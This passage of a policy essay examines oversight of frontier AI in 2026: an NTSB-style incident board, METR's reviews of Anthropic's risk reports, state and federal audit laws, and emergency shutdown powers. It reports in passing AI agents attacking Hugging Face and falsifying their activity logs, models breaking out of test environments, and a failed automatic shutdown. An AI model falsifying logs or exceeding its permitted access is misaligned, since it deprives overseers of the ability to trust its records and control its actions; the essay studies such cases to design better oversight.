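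The board also needs logs of what users typed, what the system answered, which tools it used and which alerts staff received. In 2025 the NTSB completed 529 readouts of vehicle recorders and other electronic devices. Recorders sometimes fail, and the Alaska Airlines investigators had to work without the cockpit audio. AI systems can also falsify their logs, as OpenAI's agents did with parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face attack. A company should therefore keep at least one copy where the model cannot alter it. Keeping everything raises serious privacy concerns, especially for a health chatbot. A reasonable compromise would be to delete ordinary conversations on schedule and preserve only those connected with a reported incident, with strict limits on who may read them.

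A company can refuse a request for any of this, so the board would need subpoena power, the legal authority to compel people to testify and hand over records. The NTSB has this power, but the researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack did not, and had to accept OpenAI's limits on which events they could study. US law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, though victims can still use the underlying facts. The same rule would let an AI board publish its findings without deciding who has to pay.

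Companies would also have to report serious incidents to the board, as transport operators must report significant accidents to the NTSB. The board could not study every incident in depth. The NTSB completed 1,436 investigation reports in 2025, but its board members adopted only 18 and left the rest to staff. An AI board could likewise write short reports on familiar failures and spend most of its effort on new or severe ones.

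Expert staff may be the hardest requirement to meet. The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* (2026) requests $187 million, including $145 million to support the equivalent of 445 full-time employees. The agency shrank from 445 people in fiscal 2024 to 412 by June 2025 because of departures and a federal hiring freeze. An AI board could be smaller, but it would have to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more.

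The NTSB eases its shortage of specialists by letting outside experts and the companies involved take part in investigations. Companies have a reason to help because they get early access to what investigators learn. An AI board could similarly ask a developer's engineers to explain the logs and help rerun the model. The board would need enough experts of its own to notice when the engineers' explanation was wrong, and it should write its conclusions without the engineers.

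## Outside auditors and regulators: the laws and bills of 2026

An AI investigation board would begin work only after a serious incident. Independent auditors could look for weaknesses earlier, by checking whether a company's safety claims are true. In 2026, Anthropic voluntarily let outsiders review its claims, Illinois passed a law that will require audits of the largest developers, and California decided to regulate AI auditors.

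### METR's reviews of Anthropic

On August 14 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, covering the period up to July 15. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In October the nonprofit METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with the rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. That reason may not hold for long, since models keep getting more capable. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"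 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reader of the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. But the reviewers saw only the report and not the records behind it, so they could not find problems that Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither, and its feedback did not change their conclusions.

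METR had much better access for its next assessment, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

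This time the public could check much less of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

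That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from the public, but it does not justify keeping it from a regulator. An agency bound to secrecy could read all of it and decide for itself whether METR's conclusions followed. Even full access would leave some questions open, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

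Voluntary review has already produced some results. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for break-ins by its models had missed a set of test transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. The transcripts revealed a fourth break-in, from January, earlier than the three Anthropic had disclosed in July. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The prospect of outside review evidently made Anthropic check its records more thoroughly.

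In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Amodei has compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

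Gyges goes too far in denying METR any value as a check, since METR publicly criticized Anthropic in its reviews, which also helped uncover a break-in. Gyges is right about authority, however. Anthropic also decides when a review happens. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust with a role in the company's governance may request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

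According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it also struggles to hire enough researchers, even though it has raised the money. Demand for its work is growing quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in June METR (2026) argued for regular assessments of whole companies instead of checks on single models. Assessing whole companies makes sense because they use powerful models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all, but it is a lot to ask of one nonprofit.

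### Compulsory audits in Illinois, voluntary ones in California

From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The advantage over METR's reviews is that a developer can't skip the audit in a bad year.

An auditor with good access could settle disputes that outsiders can't. When The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework in February, the dispute depended on tests of autonomy that OpenAI had chosen and run itself. An auditor could examine those tests and judge whether they were good enough. If an auditor found that a company had broken the law, Illinois could seek a fine. A weak but lawful framework would be harder to deal with, because companies write their own frameworks.

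California's governor signed two laws about auditors on September 9. SB 813 creates an official status for them called "independent verification organization". By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide what an auditor needs to qualify. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment. The agency must also write procedures for suspending auditors, for example for misrepresenting something in a report or having poor cybersecurity.

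SB 813 applies to AI systems in general, so the company behind the health chatbot could hire one of these organizations. The law gives the auditor no right to any records, so the two would negotiate what the auditor may see. The company could pay the market rate, but the payment must not depend on the audit's result.

If the auditor finds that the chatbot recommends doses without asking about the medicine's strength, SB 813 does not require the company to fix the problem or the auditor to tell the state. The auditor's annual report to the agency and the legislature only has to cover matters such as its methods, funding and governance. The auditor may redact trade secrets and security information, but it must describe what it removed and keep the original for five years.

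SB 813 also doesn't require companies to order audits. Their main incentive to do so is a provision that makes an audit carried out to a state-identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a legal claim that an AI system caused harm. If the child's parents sued, the chatbot company could cite its audit as evidence of care, but the report could help the parents' case if the company had ignored the auditor's warning about the dosing flaw.

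The bill originally offered companies far more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that it would have let private bodies certify AI models, and courts would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but a careless developer could also have gained a great deal by choosing a lenient certifier, at the expense of the people its products harmed. Legislators removed the presumption and later a proposed state commission. The milder bill passed its final Senate vote 37–0.

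The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The registry should help buyers avoid unqualified auditors, but it does not change who hires an auditor or what the client lets the auditor see. A 2025 version also let the public report an auditor's misconduct. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of running that version at $5–10 million a year. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed tighter limits on people moving between auditors and the companies they audit. Such limits matter because an auditor who hopes for a job with a client has much the same conflict of interest as one who hopes for another contract.

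### California's proposals of November 2026

On November 18 Governor Newsom published recommendations for a much stronger system. They give the state no new powers unless the legislature turns them into law. Random Lengths News names four outside experts who advised on them, including Gillian Hadfield, who wrote the 2019 cooperation paper with Askell and Brundage, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

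Under SB 53, each large developer designs its own safety practices. The recommendations would have the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out while OpenAI was still evaluating them.

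California could also order a company to shut down a model immediately in an emergency, and companies would need verified procedures for doing so. Such an order would not help if the shutdown mechanism failed, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September. Regular drills with outside observers would be a cheap way to find such failures in advance.

The most ambitious recommendation would give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. ETV Bharat reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which helps explain the concern. But a cap would be hard to enforce. Even with months of cooperation from Anthropic, METR was uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode cites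 a figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. It is unclear what share would be too high, or who would decide what counts as leading a task. If the cap covered only work done without human input, a company could have one engineer approve each step and claim to be exempt.

### Federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June. Under the draft, government-licensed auditors would check whether a frontier developer complied with the law and whether its precautions kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The draft defines risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it.

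This definition would require auditors to judge estimates they can't reliably check. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion, so the model would pass if its expected benefits were $2 billion, which the developer of any successful product might claim. If the chance were one in 100, the expected cost would be $100 billion, and the model would fail unless its benefits were enormous. Nobody can currently tell these two probabilities apart with much confidence. Auditors can test whether an alarm works, but they have no comparable way to test a company's forecast that its model will cure diseases.

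On July 23, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, the same two representatives introduced the draft's main frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days in the draft. These incidents would include a loss of control that hurt nobody, so the Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have qualified.

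The bill's other requirements increase with company size. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to join a public registry, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. The largest developers, probably about five companies, would also need a licensed verification organization to assess them continuously. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report each year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry.

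| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft; its frontier provisions became the basis of the FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House; Congress has not passed it | Leaked in October; Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of it |
| Who checks developers | Auditors with a government license | Independent auditors, plus licensed organizations for the largest developers | Evaluators without a license |
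| Power to stop a model | None | The Secretary of Commerce, after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The government, if it can show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Effect on state law | Overrides state laws on developing AI models | Overrides state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Overrides some state laws |

The FRONTIER Act's biggest addition to the draft is an emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, and for another 90 after a hearing in which the government would have to prove its case. A company that ignored an order could be fined $10 million a day, or $300 million after 30 days. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

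The bill would give the officials in charge little help in deciding when to use this power. It gives them no authority to issue subpoenas and no funding. An incident report would need only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally, unless later rules required more. Verification organizations at the largest developers would have 72 hours to refer a catastrophic risk to the Secretary, but nobody would have that duty at smaller developers. The bill also omits the whistleblower protections in the June draft, so it would not stop a company from firing an employee for telling the government about a dangerous model.

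Politico published Anthropic's draft on October 16, after the company had circulated it confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Calvin objected that it would set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model, and that it seemed to stop states from blocking dangerous models. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others, but was not sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

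Amodei replied to Calvin, conceding that the company could have handled the draft better and pointing to its support for SB 53 and his own call in June for government power to block releases. Someone can support that power in principle and still want a court to review its use, and courts can act quickly in an emergency. But a government that must prove an imminent catastrophe needs evidence, and the company holds most of it. If the standard of proof is high and the investigators are weak, the power could go unused.

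President Trump's position makes any of these plans uncertain. ETV Bharat reports that his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, but on November 19 Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. The FRONTIER Act, like every other unfinished bill, will lapse on January 3.

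### One federal rule or several state ones

AI companies have a fair complaint about separate state rules. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to three states on different deadlines, and more states could pass their own rules. A single federal law would be simpler and cover developers wherever they were based.

Congress could weaken oversight by removing state rules without replacing them with equally strong ones. The FRONTIER Act would override the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, including the Illinois audits, which have not yet begun. If a court later struck down the federal reporting duties but left the ban on state ones, companies would have no reporting duty. A sentence in the bill could prevent this by restoring the states' powers if the federal rules were struck down.

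California's proposed shutdown power might survive, since the bill leaves states some freedom to regulate how companies use AI, but its proposed audits probably would not. Congress could avoid most of the conflict by setting a national minimum and letting states go further, as long as companies could send every government the same report. SB 813 already takes this approach on a small scale by directing California's agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where possible.

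### Captured auditors, scarce experts and the cost to small firms

An auditor can favor its clients just to keep their business, without any corrupt bargain. If only five AI developers are large enough to need an auditor, and each pays the same firm $5 million a year, a harsh report could lose the firm a fifth of its business. SB 813's ban on tying an auditor's pay to its findings doesn't remove this incentive, because the developer can honor the contract and hire another firm the next year.

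Regulators could remove most of the incentive to please developers by assigning the auditor and funding audits through a levy on developers, much as every nuclear utility paid into INPO. Auditors would then have to please the regulator, which is a smaller problem but still a real one if the regulator wants to avoid bad news. The yearly check proposed in the FRONTIER Act would help expose bias but would not prevent it. A cheaper safeguard is to have a second team repeat a few audits chosen at random, because auditors have more to lose from overlooking a failure if they know their tests may be redone.

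Another objection is that governments don't understand frontier AI well enough to regulate it. California's Government Operations Agency has to judge the methods of auditors working on a technology that the best-funded laboratories struggle to measure. Private verification organizations partly address this problem because they can specialize and pay more than a government. But they recruit from the same small group of experts, as METR's hiring problems show. Singer and colleagues therefore want California to build up its evaluation ecosystem as well as its rules. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit people who can test frontier models, even though its own testing went wrong in July.

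When California was considering AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, noted that auditing was still a developing industry and that audits were expensive. A fixed cost of $5 million is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $10 million. The FRONTIER Act handles this fairly well by requiring audits only of companies that spend heavily on AI. It also requires anyone who trains a large enough model to report incidents, whatever their revenue. The June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so it would have missed a startup that had raised billions but not yet sold anything.

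Large companies could still gain from helping to write the standards. SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, who know the technology best and also know which requirements their rivals would find hardest to meet. The agency must also include AI safety experts in the groups, and may consult startups, consumer groups and unions. This should make it harder for any one company to dominate, if the less wealthy participants can afford to keep attending.

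Some critics doubt that governing AI requires special emergency powers. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the necessary measures are less sweeping than those who warn of catastrophe believe. Much of what went wrong in 2026 fits this description. Anthropic's models, for example, reached the internet because of a misconfigured test, which better security practice would have prevented. But audits find ordinary faults of this kind, so these cases support requiring them. The argument is stronger against a cap on AI-designed successors, which could hold back useful research because of a danger that nobody has yet observed.

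Any of these measures would slow companies down somewhat. A 45-day suspension could let competitors overtake a leading developer, and a mistaken one would deprive customers of a useful product without good reason. The requirement for a written finding and a prompt hearing reduces the risk of a mistake. Audits need not cause much delay if they run alongside development, but they would if a company had to wait for a single overworked evaluator.

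David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest and argued that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, at the companies' culture. Zvi largely agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, arguing that a company determined to get around a rule will find a way. INPO's experience partly supports this view, since its inspectors studied how people worked but also relied on outside penalties. A verifier that spends months inside a company can notice whether staff feel able to stop a dangerous test, but it still needs to report what it finds to someone with legal power.

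### Staff, money, access and sanctions

The money for competent verification already exists, though most of it is in private contracts. Anthropic's reported deal with Accenture works out to $200 million a year, which is more than the NTSB's budget request for 2027. It is also about twice what lawmakers have proposed for the federal center for AI standards, and about twice what INPO spent in 2010.

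A public verifier for the five largest AI developers could be fairly small. Suppose it had 150 employees, with 15 at each company, 45 more for testing and investigations, and 30 for reports, legal work and security. The NTSB's budget request allows about $326,000 per employee, but AI specialists cost more, so assume $500,000. The total would be $75 million a year before computing costs, or $15 million for each developer if they shared it equally. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of running their programs. Finding the 150 people would be harder than funding them, and the verifier would probably have to start with fewer companies or accept staff on loan under strict conflict-of-interest rules.

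Outside auditors would need to see how a company actually operates, as well as its policies. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its filters against bioweapons on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web. The company's policy would have told an auditor that the filters existed, but only someone who looked at the traffic could have discovered that they were off. Auditors therefore need live systems, logs, old versions of models and private interviews with staff, and they should be able to arrive without much warning. They have to protect trade secrets at least as well as the company does, because a leak could help rivals and hackers. They should also be free to publish their conclusions without the company's permission, even where they must withhold the evidence.

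Regulators need penalties of varying severity. If the only penalty is shutting down a model, a regulator will hesitate to impose it for a missing log or a late report, and companies will know this. The regulator could begin with a deadline for fixing the problem, continue with fines large enough to matter to a company worth over $1 trillion, and reserve suspension for serious danger. Companies should be able to appeal, but a model that poses an imminent danger should stay off during the appeal.

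A verifier also has to remain in place after a change of government. In 2022 the Biden administration created the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB, to investigate major computer intrusions. Its 2024 report on a breach at Microsoft identified the company's failures and led to changes. But the board had no subpoena power and existed under an executive order. In January 2025 the next administration dissolved it by memo while it was investigating a Chinese break-in at American telecommunications companies. The FRONTIER Act would put its duties into law, but the Secretary of Commerce could still dismiss the official in charge at any time, and Congress would have to provide the funding.
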